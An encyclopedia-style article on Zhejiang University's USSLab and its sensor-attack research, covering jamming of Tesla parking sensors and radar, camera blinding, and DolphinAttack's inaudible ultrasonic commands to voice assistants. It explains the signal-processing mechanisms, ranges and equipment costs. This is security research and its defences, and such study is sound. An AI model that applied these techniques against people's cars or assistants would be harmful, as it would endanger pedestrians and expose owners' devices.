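# Zhejiang University's USSLab: DolphinAttack and Sensor Attacks on AI-Driven Systems

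## The laboratory and how a sensor can be deceived

The Ubiquitous System Security Lab (USSLab) is a research group in the College of Electrical Engineering at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, China. The computer scientist Xu Wenyuan directs it. The group works mainly on the security of embedded systems and the internet of things, meaning the small computers inside cars, phones and household devices. Much of its research concerns sensor attacks, in which an attacker uses a physical signal, such as sound, light or radio waves, to make a sensor's reading false or useless without breaking into any software. Early examples include the lab's 2016 tests on a Tesla's sensors and DolphinAttack (2017), which gave voice assistants commands that people cannot hear.

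Such attacks matter for artificial intelligence because voice assistants and driving systems get all their information about their surroundings from sensors. A speech recogniser or an object detector processes whatever data the sensor delivers.

### Xu's earlier work and her colleagues

Xu studied at Zhejiang University and received her doctorate from Rutgers University in 2007, according to her USENIX speaker biography, *Wenyuan Xu, Zhejiang University*. Her dissertation was on defending wireless networks against radio interference. She then joined the University of South Carolina, and returned to Zhejiang as a professor in 2013. While in South Carolina, she and her colleagues examined two common devices that report measurements by radio.

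One was the tyre-pressure monitor, in which a battery-powered sensor inside each tyre measures the air pressure and broadcasts it to a control unit in the car. The unit lights a dashboard warning if the pressure is low. In 2010 Rouf, Miller and colleagues reported in *Security and Privacy Vulnerabilities of In-Car Wireless Networks* that the two systems they studied had no authentication, so the control unit accepted any message in the right format. From a nearby vehicle, the team set off false pressure warnings in a moving car. They could also pick up the sensors' broadcasts from about 40 metres away, and because each sensor repeats a fixed identifier, those broadcasts could be used to track a car.

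The other device was the utility meter. Xu's team chose the automatic-reading meters already in service, which broadcast a household's consumption to a passing truck. Smart meters were "not yet widespread", Xu wrote in *Is your utility meter getting personal?* (2012). By 2010 the United States had more than 47 million automatic-reading meters, about a third of all its meters. In *Neighborhood Watch* (2012), Rouf, Mustafa and colleagues found that the electric meter they examined sent its reading every 30 seconds whether or not a truck was near, with no protection against eavesdropping or forgery. They made a standard handheld reader display a false reading.

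In both cases the sensor measured correctly, and the false number entered afterwards, on the radio link. Engineers can prevent this by having the sender attach a cryptographic code to each message and the receiver reject messages whose code is wrong. The lab's later work in Hangzhou dealt with attacks on the measurement itself, which happens before there is a message to protect.

Two colleagues, Ji Xiaoyu and Yan Chen, are co-authors on most of that later work. (Western publications print the family name last, as Wenyuan Xu, Xiaoyu Ji and Chen Yan.) Ji came to Zhejiang's Department of Electrical Engineering with a doctorate from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, according to dblp's *Xiaoyu Ji 0001*. Yan's doctoral thesis, written at the lab, won an outstanding-dissertation award in 2021 from the Chinese council of the ACM, a computing society. Ji and Yan supervise students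 with Xu, including Jiang, who works on electromagnetic interference.

The group now also publishes on the safety of generative models. Ji's publication list, *Peer-reviewed Conference Papers and Journal Papers*, includes SafeGen (2024), a method for keeping text-to-image models from producing sexually explicit pictures. It also includes a 2026 paper on sensor attacks against vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements.

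### From a physical signal to a number

A microphone processes a signal in much the same way as other sensors. Sound pushes on a thin diaphragm, and the transducer, the part that turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal, converts its movement into a weak voltage. An amplifier enlarges the voltage, and a filter removes unwanted frequencies. An analogue-to-digital converter, or digitiser, then measures the voltage many thousands of times a second and records each measurement as a number. The numbers travel over a short data link to a processor, where software treats them as a recording of the sound in the room.

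Other sensors have different transducers but similar electronics, so the same amplifier weakness can appear in both a microphone and a thermometer. Some sensors, called active sensors, also have a transmitter. LiDAR, for example, maps its surroundings in three dimensions by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. The ultrasonic parking sensors in a car's bumper also send out pulses and detect the echoes. A microphone is a passive sensor because it only receives.

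No stage in this path checks the one before it. The amplifier enlarges any voltage at its input, whatever produced it, and the digitiser converts whatever comes out of the amplifier. Yan, Shin and colleagues, in *SoK*, a 2020 paper by researchers at Zhejiang, the Korean institute KAIST and the University of Michigan, call this a "chain of blind trust". (SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a label that security conferences give to surveys.)

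Ordinary software security does little to stop sensor attacks. Programmers scan code for mistakes, test it with malformed input to see whether it crashes, and sign updates so that nobody can swap in a different program. These measures protect the program and its data only after the sensor's signal has been digitised. A false voltage introduced before that point becomes a well-formed number that arrives from the right device over the right connection. Cryptography does not help either. Fu and Xu (2018) point out in *Risks of Trusting the Physics of Sensors* that a secure processor will sign false sensor data as readily as true data. A sound wave carries no signature, and Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) hold in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* that nobody can authenticate the conversion from a physical quantity to an electrical one, even in principle.

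Fu and Xu describe a case in which radio waves aimed at a thermocouple, an electrical thermometer, made the attached software display −1,409 °F, far below absolute zero. A plausibility check would have caught that value, but an attacker with good control over the signal would choose one that the check would miss, such as room temperature for a hot oven. For this reason, Fu and Xu recommend that systems compare sensors that work on different physical principles, and that manufacturers give software access to more of a sensor's internal state than the final reading.

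### Jamming and spoofing

An attacker can use a false signal to jam a sensor or to spoof it. Jamming drowns out the signal the sensor needs, so it cannot measure; much of the literature calls this denial of service. Spoofing sends a crafted signal that the sensor registers as a real measurement.

Jamming and spoofing are both possible with the same sensor and the same kind of signal. Many phones and drones contain motion sensors with microscopic moving parts that vibrate strongly at a particular pitch, their resonant frequency. Loud sound near that pitch can jam a drone's gyroscope, which measures rotation, by making its output seemingly random, and the drone may no longer be able to fly properly. Yan and colleagues compare this with an experiment by Trippel and others, including Xu, on a toy car that its user steers by tilting a phone. The researchers used carefully shaped sound to produce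 false acceleration readings and drove the car while the phone lay still. This sort of spoofing usually takes more skill than jamming because the attacker must produce a specific false reading rather than noise.

Some tricks fall outside both terms. Pointing a hairdryer at a thermometer produces a high reading, but the sensor has correctly measured the hot air around it. Yan and colleagues exclude such cases because no improvement to the sensor would stop them. The same goes for an altered road sign that a camera captures accurately but the recognition software misreads.

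### In-band, out-of-range and cross-field signals

The lab's most recent general account of the subject is *SoK*, a survey by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) that appeared at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. Every sensor is built to map some physical quantity to a reading, y = f(x), and Xiao and colleagues call this intended mapping in-band. Real components also respond to things outside the intended mapping, and the survey divides these unintended responses into two classes.

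| Signal | Relation to the sensor's purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In-band | Right kind, right range | Laser pulses that a LiDAR registers as echoes |
| Out-of-range | Right kind, but too strong or at the wrong frequency | Ultrasound reaching a microphone |
| Cross-field | Wrong physical kind | Sound disturbing a motion sensor |

The survey uses in-band signals as a baseline and does not count them as a hardware weakness, so it leaves LiDAR spoofing out of its catalogue. This exclusion defines the survey's scope and does not reflect how dangerous the attack is. Even a LiDAR made of flawless parts would register a well-timed laser pulse from an attacker, because it is designed to receive laser pulses, so better components alone cannot solve the problem.

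Out-of-range weaknesses come from the limits of real materials and circuits. A microphone is meant for sound between 20 Hz and 20 kHz, but its diaphragm also responds to ultrasound, which is above 20 kHz and inaudible to people, and the microphone still produces a voltage. A signal can also be too strong for a sensor. An optical sensor can turn only a limited amount of light into current, and above that limit its output stays at the maximum even when the scene changes.

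Cross-field weaknesses depend on energy conversions that the designer did not plan. Xiao and colleagues list seven forms of physical signal (acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical) and arrange them in a seven-by-seven grid whose cells each represent the conversion of one form into another. A sensor is open to attack if some path through the grid leads from a signal the attacker can send to an electrical signal in the circuit. The path can have several steps, as when laser light of varying brightness makes a microphone register speech. The light heats the material, the heat moves the diaphragm, and the movement produces a voltage. Radio waves have a shorter route because any wire in the circuit can act as an antenna, most efficiently when its length is near a quarter of the wavelength.

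The grid also shows gaps in the research. Xiao and colleagues found no attack that used heat directly, even though amplifiers drift with temperature. They attribute this to heat being hard to send over a distance and hard to change quickly. Not every possible path is worth defending, either. Radio interference rarely works against the moving parts of a motion sensor, probably because they are far too small to pick up ordinary radio wavelengths.

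Manufacturers are unlikely to find these weaknesses by accident. They normally test a sensor's accuracy with the signals it is supposed to measure. Electromagnetic compatibility tests do expose devices to radio interference, but only over limited frequency ranges, and datasheets seldom mention how a sensor responds to anything else.

The borders between the classes are partly a matter of convention, and the two papers classify some of the same physical effects differently. In the 2020 paper, "in-band" referred to frequency alone, so a camera blinded by a bright visible laser counted as in-band. The newer scheme classes the same laser as out-of-range because it is too strong. Yan and colleagues grouped sound acting on a motion sensor with vibration at too high a frequency, while Xiao and colleagues call it cross-field because they treat sound and mechanical movement as separate kinds of signal.

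### How the circuit shapes a false signal

The 2020 paper by Yan and colleagues separates an attack into signal injection, which is how a signal gets into the circuit, and measurement shaping, which is how the circuit then turns that signal into a useful reading.

The notation comes from ordinary signal processing. Each component is a function that takes the output of the component before it, plus some noise. For a sensor with three components the final reading is

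y = f₃(f₂(f₁(x, n₁), n₂), n₃)

where x is the true physical signal and n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the noise at each stage. Engineers usually assume that the noise is accidental. Yan and colleagues add a deliberate part to it: at stage i the noise becomes nᵢ + hᵢ(aᵢ), where aᵢ is the signal the attacker sends and hᵢ describes how that signal gets into the circuit at that point. The attacker's task is to find signals that bring y close to a chosen false value.

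An injected signal can enter at the transducer, as sound usually does, or behind it. Radio waves often enter behind it, for instance through the wire between a microphone and its amplifier, where the true signal is still weak and a small disturbance has a large effect.

Once inside, the false signal often has the wrong frequency and would be filtered away or ignored. Several ordinary imperfections can rescue it:

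- **Saturation.** A component reaches its maximum output and stays there. This hides the true signal, and it can also add a constant offset to the reading.
- **Nonlinearity.** Real amplifiers do not enlarge every input in exact proportion. Their output contains a small squared term, and squaring a mixture of two frequencies, f₁ and f₂, produces new ones, including the difference f₁ − f₂. Two tones too high to hear but 1 kHz apart can thus leave an audible 1 kHz tone in the recording.
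- **Aliasing.** A digitiser that takes 1,000 samples a second cannot tell a 990 Hz signal from a 10 Hz one, because both give the same samples.
- **Imperfect filtering.** No filter cuts off sharply at its limit, so some of a strong unwanted signal gets through to the next stage.

The paper also lists envelope detection, in which small protective parts of the circuit recover a slow signal from the changing strength of a fast one, much as a simple AM radio does.

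Yan and colleagues could describe many published attacks as chains of five or fewer such steps. The model is useful mainly for defence, because an attack needs every step in its chain and a designer can stop it by blocking one. A defence against aliasing, for example, can then carry over from one type of sensor to another. The model is less useful for calculation. Yan and colleagues call its ability to predict new attacks rudimentary, and they concede that some of the functions, especially the one for radio waves leaking into wires, may be hard to model accurately. In practice, researchers often sweep a range of frequencies and watch for the strongest response.

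### The usual threat model

The attacker needs a sensor to practise on for that sweep. Most work in this field shares a threat model, the stated set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, owns and can reach. The attacker cannot touch or alter the victim's device, but can buy an identical one beforehand, take it apart and measure how it responds. During the attack, the attacker judges success from outside, by watching an indicator light or what the device does.

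The assumption is reasonable for mass-produced goods, since anyone can buy the same phone, but it limits what a successful experiment proves. A team that has spent weeks finding the resonant frequency of one model of gyroscope has shown that a prepared attacker can disturb that model. This doesn't show whether someone without that preparation could disturb an unknown device. Xiao and colleagues warn that researchers tend to pick threat models that favour their attacks, which can make the attacks look more practical than they are.

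To correct for this, the survey rates published attacks by the knowledge they need, their range, and the cost and size of the equipment. Ultrasound attacks on microphones don't require knowledge of the particular model, because nonlinearity is common to microphones, and their longest demonstrated range is about 20 metres. Sound attacks on motion sensors require knowledge of the sensor's resonant frequency, and their longest demonstrated range is 7.7 metres. Lasers have reached microphones at 25 metres, but at such distances they need a steady mount, such as a tripod, and stable aim. Many radio attacks work only within 10 centimetres, and some use equipment that costs more than $10,000.

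These ratings cover only knowledge of the sensor. An attacker who wants to make a car brake or a voice assistant open a door must also know what the system does with a false reading. A driving system, for example, may discount a single sensor that disagrees with the rest.

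## The 2016 tests on Tesla's parking sensors, radar and cameras

In 2016 the lab tested how production cars respond when their sensors receive false signals. Yan, then a doctoral student, and Xu worked with Liu Jianhao, who directed a vehicle security team at Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company. They presented the results that August at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The accompanying paper, *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), describes attacks on three kinds of sensor in a Tesla Model S: the ultrasonic parking sensors in its bumpers, the radar in its front grille and the forward-facing camera on its windscreen. Each attack used the kind of signal that the sensor normally receives: ultrasound, radio waves or light.

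These sensors supplied data to Autopilot, Tesla's name for a group of driver-assistance functions. The functions include automatic steering and cruise control for the open road, and low-speed features such as self-parking and Summon, which parks the car while the driver stands outside.

In May 2016 Joshua Brown died when the Model S he was driving on Autopilot hit a lorry that had turned across the road. Tesla's engineers had two theories, according to Naked Security's *Tesla Model S's autopilot can be blinded with off-the-shelf hardware* (2016). Either the camera and radar both missed the white trailer against a bright sky, or only the camera missed it and the software rejected the radar's detection as false, perhaps mistaking the trailer for an overpass or a sign.

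### Earlier experiments on cameras and LiDAR

Before the Zhejiang team's tests, Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues had attacked a camera system and a LiDAR in the laboratory, using commodity hardware that cost less than $60 (*Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, 2015). They left out radar partly because transmitting on its frequencies in the Netherlands would have required a licence.

The camera experiments exploited automatic exposure. A camera takes time to adapt to a sudden bright light, and until it does, the software may have no usable image. In a dark room, a group of infrared lamps half a metre from the camera blanked most of the picture for about five seconds.

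The team attacked the LiDAR by timing pulses to arrive while it waited for echoes. Light takes about 1.33 microseconds to travel 200 metres and back, so a LiDAR with that range must wait at least that long after each pulse. If an attacker's pulse arrives during the wait, the LiDAR registers it as an echo, and the pulse's delay determines how far away the false object appears. Petit and colleagues made copies of a wall one metre away appear at 40, 50 and 70 metres. The LiDAR's tracking software classified the copies as large unknown objects and occasionally as cars, but it failed to follow one copy as a single object, giving it three different identity numbers in less than half a second.

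Neither device was connected to a driving system, so these experiments could not show what a car would do. Yan, Xu and Liu ran experiments on ultrasonic sensors and radar, many of them on complete cars. They believed nobody had experimentally attacked these sensors on vehicles before.

### How a parking sensor measures distance

A parking sensor times the first echo of each short burst of sound it sends out. The distance to the obstacle is

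d = ½ · t · c

where t is the time until the echo returns and c is the speed of sound in air, about 340 metres per second. The half is there because the sound travels to the obstacle and back. Parking sensors look for obstacles up to about 2 metres away. Sound covers the 4-metre round trip in 4 ÷ 340 seconds, or about 11.8 milliseconds, so the sensor can ignore anything that arrives later.

The sensor uses one transducer both to send bursts and to detect their echoes. After each burst, the transducer keeps vibrating briefly and cannot detect an echo until it settles. The burst and the settling time together last about a millisecond, so by the same formula, the sensor cannot detect anything closer than roughly 17 centimetres.

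### False echoes

The sensor reports only the nearest obstacle, so it uses the first plausible echo and ignores later ones. A false echo therefore works only if it arrives before the real one. If a wall is 2 metres from the bumper, a false echo that arrives 5.9 milliseconds after the sensor emits its pulse makes the wall seem 1 metre away, but one that arrives after 12 milliseconds has no effect. Spoofing alone can only make obstacles seem closer. An attacker must also drown out the real echo to make an obstacle seem farther away.

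This window is hard to hit. A car may send a burst only once every 100 milliseconds or more, so the window is open less than 12% of the time. Cars also vary the interval, which makes the next burst hard to predict. The team didn't try to predict the bursts but sent repeated pulses, some of which arrived at the right moment.

This worked, but Yan, Xu and Liu had little control over the displayed distance. It jumped, swung between near and far, or hovered around one value, and in most cases they saw only random disturbance. When nothing was in range, they could make a phantom obstacle appear on the display. Xu told Forbes that the team could make the Tesla stop when it should not, but the paper documents only changes in the readings.

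### Why noise can hide an obstacle

Jamming needs no precise timing. The team first played continuous ultrasound at eight stand-alone sensors in the laboratory: six general-purpose distance sensors, one aftermarket car sensor and one manufacturer's complete parking system. All eight had detected a real obstacle beforehand. Under jamming, some reported an obstacle at zero distance and others reported none.

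The difference comes from how each sensor detects an echo. A simple sensor compares incoming sound with a fixed threshold. Jamming noise exceeds that threshold as soon as the sensor starts receiving after its own burst, so the sensor registers an echo from something very close. A more sophisticated sensor measures the background noise and raises its threshold to match, so that ordinary noise does not cause false alarms. Loud, continuous jamming pushes the threshold above the strength of the real echo, and the sensor finds no echo and reports the maximum distance.

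In their slides for the talk, Liu, Yan and Xu asked the audience whether a jammed car should read zero distance or maximum distance. Zero is safer for whatever is behind the car, but it would let anyone with a source of loud ultrasound stop the car from parking. Maximum distance keeps the car usable in noisy places but can make it miss a real obstacle.

The team tested an Audi Q3, a Volkswagen Tiguan, a Ford Fiesta and the Model S, and all four behaved in the second way. Each car had detected the obstacle before the jamming began, but lost it during the jamming without sounding an alarm. On the Tesla, the distance display disappeared and the dashboard showed tyre pressures instead.

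Most seriously, the Model S failed to stop for obstacles and hit them when its sensors were jammed while it was moving by itself in self-parking and Summon modes. In one Summon demonstration, it hit the jammer, which then stopped working.

Jamming removed obstacles from the Tesla's parking display from as far as 10 metres away, but to make the car hit something in self-parking or Summon mode, the source had to be within 20 centimetres, or within 1 metre with stronger equipment. Yan, Xu and Liu attribute the difference between the 20-centimetre and 1-metre ranges to power, but they do not explain why the display could be jammed from so much farther away than the automatic functions. They did not try to maximise the range and expected more power to extend it.

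The team also hid obstacles without sending any signal, by wrapping a car or a person in sound-absorbing foam that removed most of the echo. In preliminary experiments, a second sound wave could cancel an ultrasonic pulse, but doing this against a car would require much faster and more complex equipment.

### Radar

Radio waves travel almost a million times faster than sound. An echo from 2 metres away returns in about 13 billionths of a second, which is too short for the simple timing method of a parking sensor. Automotive radar usually measures a change in frequency instead. It transmits continuously while raising the frequency at a steady rate. By the time an echo returns, the radar is already transmitting at a higher frequency, and the gap between the two shows how long the echo took. If the frequency rises by m hertz per second and the gap is f hertz, the distance is

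d = c · f / (2m)

where c is now the speed of light. Movement also shifts the frequency of an echo, through the Doppler effect, so the radar repeats the sweep at different rates to separate an object's distance from its speed.

The design of the Tesla's radar was not public, so the team worked out its signal by taking measurements in front of the car. They then parked the Model S between 2 and 3 metres from a cart that held their equipment, which the dashboard showed as a car. The image vanished from the dashboard as soon as the team transmitted radio interference and came back when they stopped. They repeated this many times with Autopilot on and off, as a driver could switch it on while the car stood still. The attack worked from a greater distance and a wider angle with Autopilot on. The team suspected this was because the software changed its detection threshold to track objects.

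Spoofing the radar was much less successful. The team copied the form of its signal, but the radar transmits for only a small part of each cycle, so they had little chance of placing a false echo at the right moment. While varying their signal, they happened to see the displayed car's distance change periodically, but they could not choose the distance. Yan, Xu and Liu report only that an object already on the display seemed to move, although *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2020 survey by Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, describes the result as a false object.

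The paper's abstract describes the equipment as "off-the-shelf", but Xu told Forbes that the radar equipment cost about three times as much as a Model S, which then started at $70,000. The team used the equipment through a manufacturer's laboratory in Beijing.

### Cameras

The team tested the camera on a bench, with a calibration board one metre in front of it, and recorded how much of the image remained visible. A bright LED hid the middle of the image when aimed at the board and the whole image when aimed straight at the camera. A visible laser had almost no effect when aimed at the board, but it blinded the camera for about three seconds when aimed directly at it. A wobbling beam, meant to imitate an unsteady hand, also degraded the image.

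A laser held within half a metre of the camera for a few seconds permanently damaged its image sensor. This left a dark line across the image, and only replacing the sensor would have fixed it.

An infrared LED had no effect on the camera. Yan, Xu and Liu assumed that a filter blocked the infrared light, and called this a sign of good hardware. The camera that Petit and colleagues tested a year earlier had been vulnerable to infrared, so whether the attack works depends on the camera. Petit and colleagues had suggested a removable infrared filter, but noted that cameras that use infrared for night vision could use the filter only by day.

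### Did the team deceive Autopilot?

Press headlines described the results as an attack on Autopilot as a whole. The experiments support a narrower claim.

| Sensor | Shown on a car | Shown only on a bench | Never tried at driving speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic | False or missing obstacles on displays; Model S struck obstacles while parking itself | Zero-distance readings under jamming | Not applicable: the sensors serve low-speed manoeuvres |
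| Radar | Equipment cart vanished from a stationary Tesla's display; displayed distance changed without control | None | Hiding a vehicle from a moving car |
| Camera | No result in the paper | Temporary blinding and permanent damage | Any effect on steering or braking |

The team deceived the parking functions, since false readings changed what the car did. The radar tests changed the dashboard display, but because the car was stationary, the team could not tell from them whether a driver-assistance system would still brake for an object that had disappeared from the display. It might do so if, for example, the camera had detected the object.

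This uncertainty matters because of how Tesla combined its sensors. Tesla explained in September 2016, in *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016), that radar had until then only supplemented the camera. The company then announced a software update that let the car act on radar without waiting for the camera to confirm an object. *Tesla updates software to improve radar* (2016), a news report, dates the start of the update to 21 September, about six weeks after the talk. Jamming the radar could plausibly have done more harm after the update, but the DEF CON tests cover only the earlier software.

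The team also hid only the cart that the interference came from. To cause a motorway crash, an attacker would have to hide a different vehicle, probably by transmitting from a car in front of the Tesla and keeping the beam on the Tesla's radar. Xu told Forbes that this would "presumably" work, but the team had not tried it, partly because they feared that the Tesla would accelerate into their equipment.

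There is even less evidence from a complete car for the camera attack. Xu told Forbes that pointing LEDs at the devices on a Tesla blinded its camera, but the paper gives no measurements of this from a car and does not describe how Autopilot responded.

### Tesla's reply

The researchers had reported their findings to Tesla in March 2016, five months before the talk. In a statement to Forbes, Tesla thanked Xu's team and said it had so far been unable to reproduce "any real-world cases that pose risk to Tesla drivers". It confirmed that it would not update its vehicles in response.

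Tesla did not dispute the measurements, and Xu agreed that attacks on the road were unlikely because they would require a highly motivated attacker with a budget. That assessment is fair for the radar attack but fits the parking attack less well, since the ultrasonic equipment was cheap and the main obstacle was getting within a metre of the car. Tesla's statement also mentioned only risks to drivers, although pedestrians are most at risk when a parking car fails to stop.

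### Proposed defences and the 2018 follow-up

The DEF CON paper has no section on the software and hardware countermeasures promised in its abstract. In an interview quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Hack Tesla S's Autopilot System*, Xu said that a radar that detects extreme noise should warn the central computer that it may not be working properly. The sensor could then report that it cannot measure, instead of reporting "zero distance" or "nothing there". Craig Smith, a car security specialist, told Forbes that a car should stop when its sensors' readings seriously conflict. He thought manufacturers should deal with jamming first because it is the easiest attack to carry out.

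The lab returned to the parking sensors in a 2018 journal article by Xu, Yan and colleagues, *Analyzing and Enhancing the Security of Ultrasonic Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles*. It dealt with the unstable readings of 2016. According to Modas and colleagues, an adaptive spoofer listens to the sensor's signals, adjusts to them, removes the real echoes and adds a false one. It can hold a phantom obstacle steady at any distance within the sensor's range. The article also proposes two defences. In one, a sensor varies the bursts it sends and rejects echoes that do not match. In the other, the car checks whether the readings of several sensors are consistent.

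Other researchers extended the attack to moving vehicles in *SoundFence* (2021) and found that even less capable attackers could easily create steady false obstacles. Their defence, which works with commercial sensors, detected most of the abnormal readings and raised few false alarms.

### Tesla's later sensor changes

Tesla has since removed radar and ultrasonic sensors from many of its cars. According to Tesla's support note, it began removing radar from the Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and from the Model S and Model X in 2022. In October 2022 it announced that it would drop the ultrasonic sensors, starting with the Model 3 and Model Y (Electrek, 2022). According to Tesla's *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* page, the Cybertruck has no radar and relies on cameras, as do the Model 3 and Model Y built for Europe and the Middle East.

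Electrek attributed the policy to Tesla's view that, because roads suit drivers who navigate by sight, cars should do the same with cameras and neural networks. The policy has no known link to the 2016 tests. The radar and ultrasonic attacks don't work on cars without those sensors, but these cars also can't make the comparison between different kinds of sensor that Fu and Xu recommended. If someone blinds a camera, the software can compare its picture only with those from other cameras.

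## DolphinAttack: voice commands people cannot hear

In 2017 the lab showed that an attacker can use ultrasound to give commands to Siri, Alexa and other voice assistants without anyone nearby hearing them. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) shifted speech to frequencies above 20 kHz, outside a microphone's intended range, and played it at phones, a smart speaker and a car. The microphones turned the ultrasound back into ordinary speech, and the assistants carried out the commands. The work won the best paper award at CCS, a leading computer security conference. No Chinese university had won it before, according to Zhejiang University's *Phone Hacking* (2018).

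### How a microphone recovers the speech

The attack uses amplitude modulation. The attacker starts with a steady ultrasonic tone, the carrier, and makes its strength rise and fall with the speech. If m is the speech signal and f is the carrier frequency, the transmitted sound is

s = (1 + m) · cos(2πft)

A perfect microphone would only enlarge s, and its filter would then remove it. In a real one, nonlinearity adds a squared term:

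output = A·s + B·s²

The first term contains only ultrasound. The second can be expanded with the identity cos²x = ½ + ½cos 2x:

B·s² = (B/2)(1 + m)² + (B/2)(1 + m)² · cos(4πft)

The part with the cosine lies around twice the carrier frequency, even further above the audible range. The low-frequency remainder is

(B/2)(1 + m)² = B/2 + B·m + (B/2)·m²

B/2 is a constant and makes no sound. B·m is a copy of the original speech, and (B/2)·m² is distortion.

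Suppose the "speech" is a single 2 kHz tone at full strength and the carrier is at 25 kHz. Varying the carrier's strength adds frequencies 2 kHz below and above it, so the sound travels through the air at 23, 25 and 27 kHz, all too high for people to hear. Inside the microphone, the term B·m restores the 2 kHz tone, and the squared term adds a 4 kHz tone with a quarter of its amplitude. Real speech contains many frequencies and produces many such extra tones, but they are usually weak enough for a speech recogniser to recognise the words.

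The microphone's filter cannot prevent this because it sits just before the digitiser, after the diaphragm and amplifier, where the squaring takes place. The signal already contains the 2 kHz tone when it reaches the filter, which removes the ultrasound but lets the tone through because its frequency is audible.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed this on two common types of microphone. They found the 2 kHz tone in the signal before it reached the separate amplifier, so moving the filter ahead of that amplifier would not have been enough. They then tested the word "Hey" on a standard measure of distortion, where recognisers usually accept a voice that scores below 8. The word scored 3.1 when a phone played it aloud and 7.6 when it arrived by ultrasound, so the ultrasonic version was more distorted but still usable.

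### BackDoor and other work in 2017

Roy, Hassanieh and Roy Choudhury (2017), of the University of Illinois, had already used the same effect. In June 2017 they reported in *BackDoor* that two ultrasonic tones leave a lower-frequency "shadow" in a microphone's recording. Tones at 40 and 50 kHz, for example, leave one at 10 kHz. They found such shadows in recordings from phones, a laptop, a smartwatch, a video camera and hearing aids.

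The Illinois team used the effect to send data at 4 kilobits per second to a phone one metre away. They also used it to jam secret recordings. When the inaudible jammer was running within 3.5 metres, human listeners and speech software could make out less than 15% of the words in a recording.

Zhang and colleagues cite BackDoor but describe its recovered signal as a single tone, which understates the Illinois team's work. DolphinAttack's advance was to make the recovered signal intelligible speech. Receiving BackDoor's data required special software, whereas DolphinAttack needs only the software a voice assistant already has. Song and Mittal independently developed a similar attack and published it in August 2017 as *Inaudible Voice Commands*. Their conference poster reports that it worked on an Android phone and an Amazon Echo from 2 to 3 metres away.

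### Waking an assistant and giving it a command

A voice assistant normally does nothing until someone presses a button or says a wake phrase such as "Hey Siri". An attacker who cannot touch the device must therefore use the wake phrase before giving a command.

Some assistants are harder to wake than others. In 2017, Alexa responded to anyone who said its name clearly. Siri was trained on its owner's voice during set-up and was supposed to wake only for that voice, but once awake it accepted commands from anyone.

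Zhang and colleagues tested this protection with synthetic voices. They trained Siri on one voice from Google's text-to-speech software and tried 89 others. Siri recognised a command to make a phone call in all 89 voices, but only 35 (39%) woke it. An attacker with no recording of the owner could therefore try one voice after another. The test does not show how often this would succeed against a real person, since the "owner" was a single synthetic voice.

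An attacker with a recording of the owner might not have to guess. The team assembled "Hey Siri" from fragments of other words spoken in the voice used to train Siri, and both versions woke the phone.

### Tests on 16 devices

The team tested 16 device models and seven speech recognition systems. For each device, they measured the greatest distance at which ultrasound could wake the assistant and the greatest distance at which an already awake assistant recognised a command. They counted a command as successful only if the assistant got every word right. The table gives some of the results.

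| Device | Assistant | Maximum distance for a command | Maximum distance for waking |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | Siri | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | Alexa | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | Siri | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Lenovo ThinkPad T440p | Cortana | 58 cm | 8 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | Siri | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Audi Q3 | Built-in voice control | 10 cm | Not applicable |
| iPhone 6s | Siri | 4 cm | 12 cm |
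| iPhone 6 Plus | Siri | Failed | 2 cm |

Attack distances ranged from 2 to 175 cm across the devices. They differed widely between products with the same assistant, which suggests that the microphone and its circuits matter more than the speech recogniser. But two iPhones of the same model gave similar results.

The iPhone 6 Plus largely resisted the attack. It did not recognise any inaudible command, and ultrasound could wake it only from 2 cm. Zhang and colleagues cite its microphone as an example for other manufacturers, but they do not explain what made it different. The later iPhone 7 Plus was vulnerable again.

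The team measured these distances under favourable conditions. They chose the carrier frequency and the amount of modulation separately for each device, and some phones responded only at a few frequencies. They also aimed the sound straight at the microphone that gave the best result. The basic effect works without knowledge of the device model, but the ranges in the table depended on practising on that model.

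Background noise made commands less reliable. The team played recordings of an office, a café and a street while attacking an Apple Watch. The watch recognised "Turn on airplane mode" 100% of the time with the office noise, 80% with the café noise and only 30% with the street noise, though it still recognised "Hey Siri" 90% of the time with the street noise. The team attribute the difference to length, since a longer command has more words that the watch can misrecognise. Language mattered much less, with average success rates between 96% and 100% for three phrases in English, Chinese, German, French and Spanish.

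The team built a portable version of the equipment around a smartphone, with extra parts that cost less than $3. It worked on an Apple Watch from up to 27 cm away, close enough for an attacker to use it while walking past.

### What an attacker could do with a command

The harm depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. The team made an iPhone start a FaceTime video call, which could let an attacker watch and listen to the room, and put a phone into airplane mode, which cuts off its wireless connections. They also list opening a malicious website and sending fake messages as possible attacks. The Echo recognised the phrase "Open the back door", but the test did not check whether a real lock would open.

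An inaudible command in Chinese changed the navigation system in the Audi Q3. The attack required a loudspeaker within 10 cm of the microphone, and somebody had to switch on the car's voice control first. The experiment did not involve the steering or brakes.

An owner might also notice the attack, because assistants usually light up the screen or answer aloud. The attack is therefore most plausible when the device is unattended or in a pocket. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make the attack less noticeable by first telling the device to dim its screen and lower its volume.

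### Longer range and newer assistants

DolphinAttack looks like a limited threat because an attacker less than 2 metres from a device is usually in the same room as its owner. Turning up the power does not solve the attacker's problem, because loudspeakers are nonlinear too. At high power, a speaker converts some of the ultrasound into audible speech before it reaches the target. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Roy, Shen and colleagues, 2018) reports that this made Song and Mittal's attack partly audible.

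Roy, Shen and colleagues designed a transmitter that avoided the problem. It woke an Amazon Echo about half the time from 7 metres and reached a Samsung phone from as far as 9 metres, while the sound it leaked stayed too quiet for people to hear. The attack also worked from outside a house if the windows were open, but it failed when the doors and windows were closed. The team did not determine whether a more powerful signal would get through.

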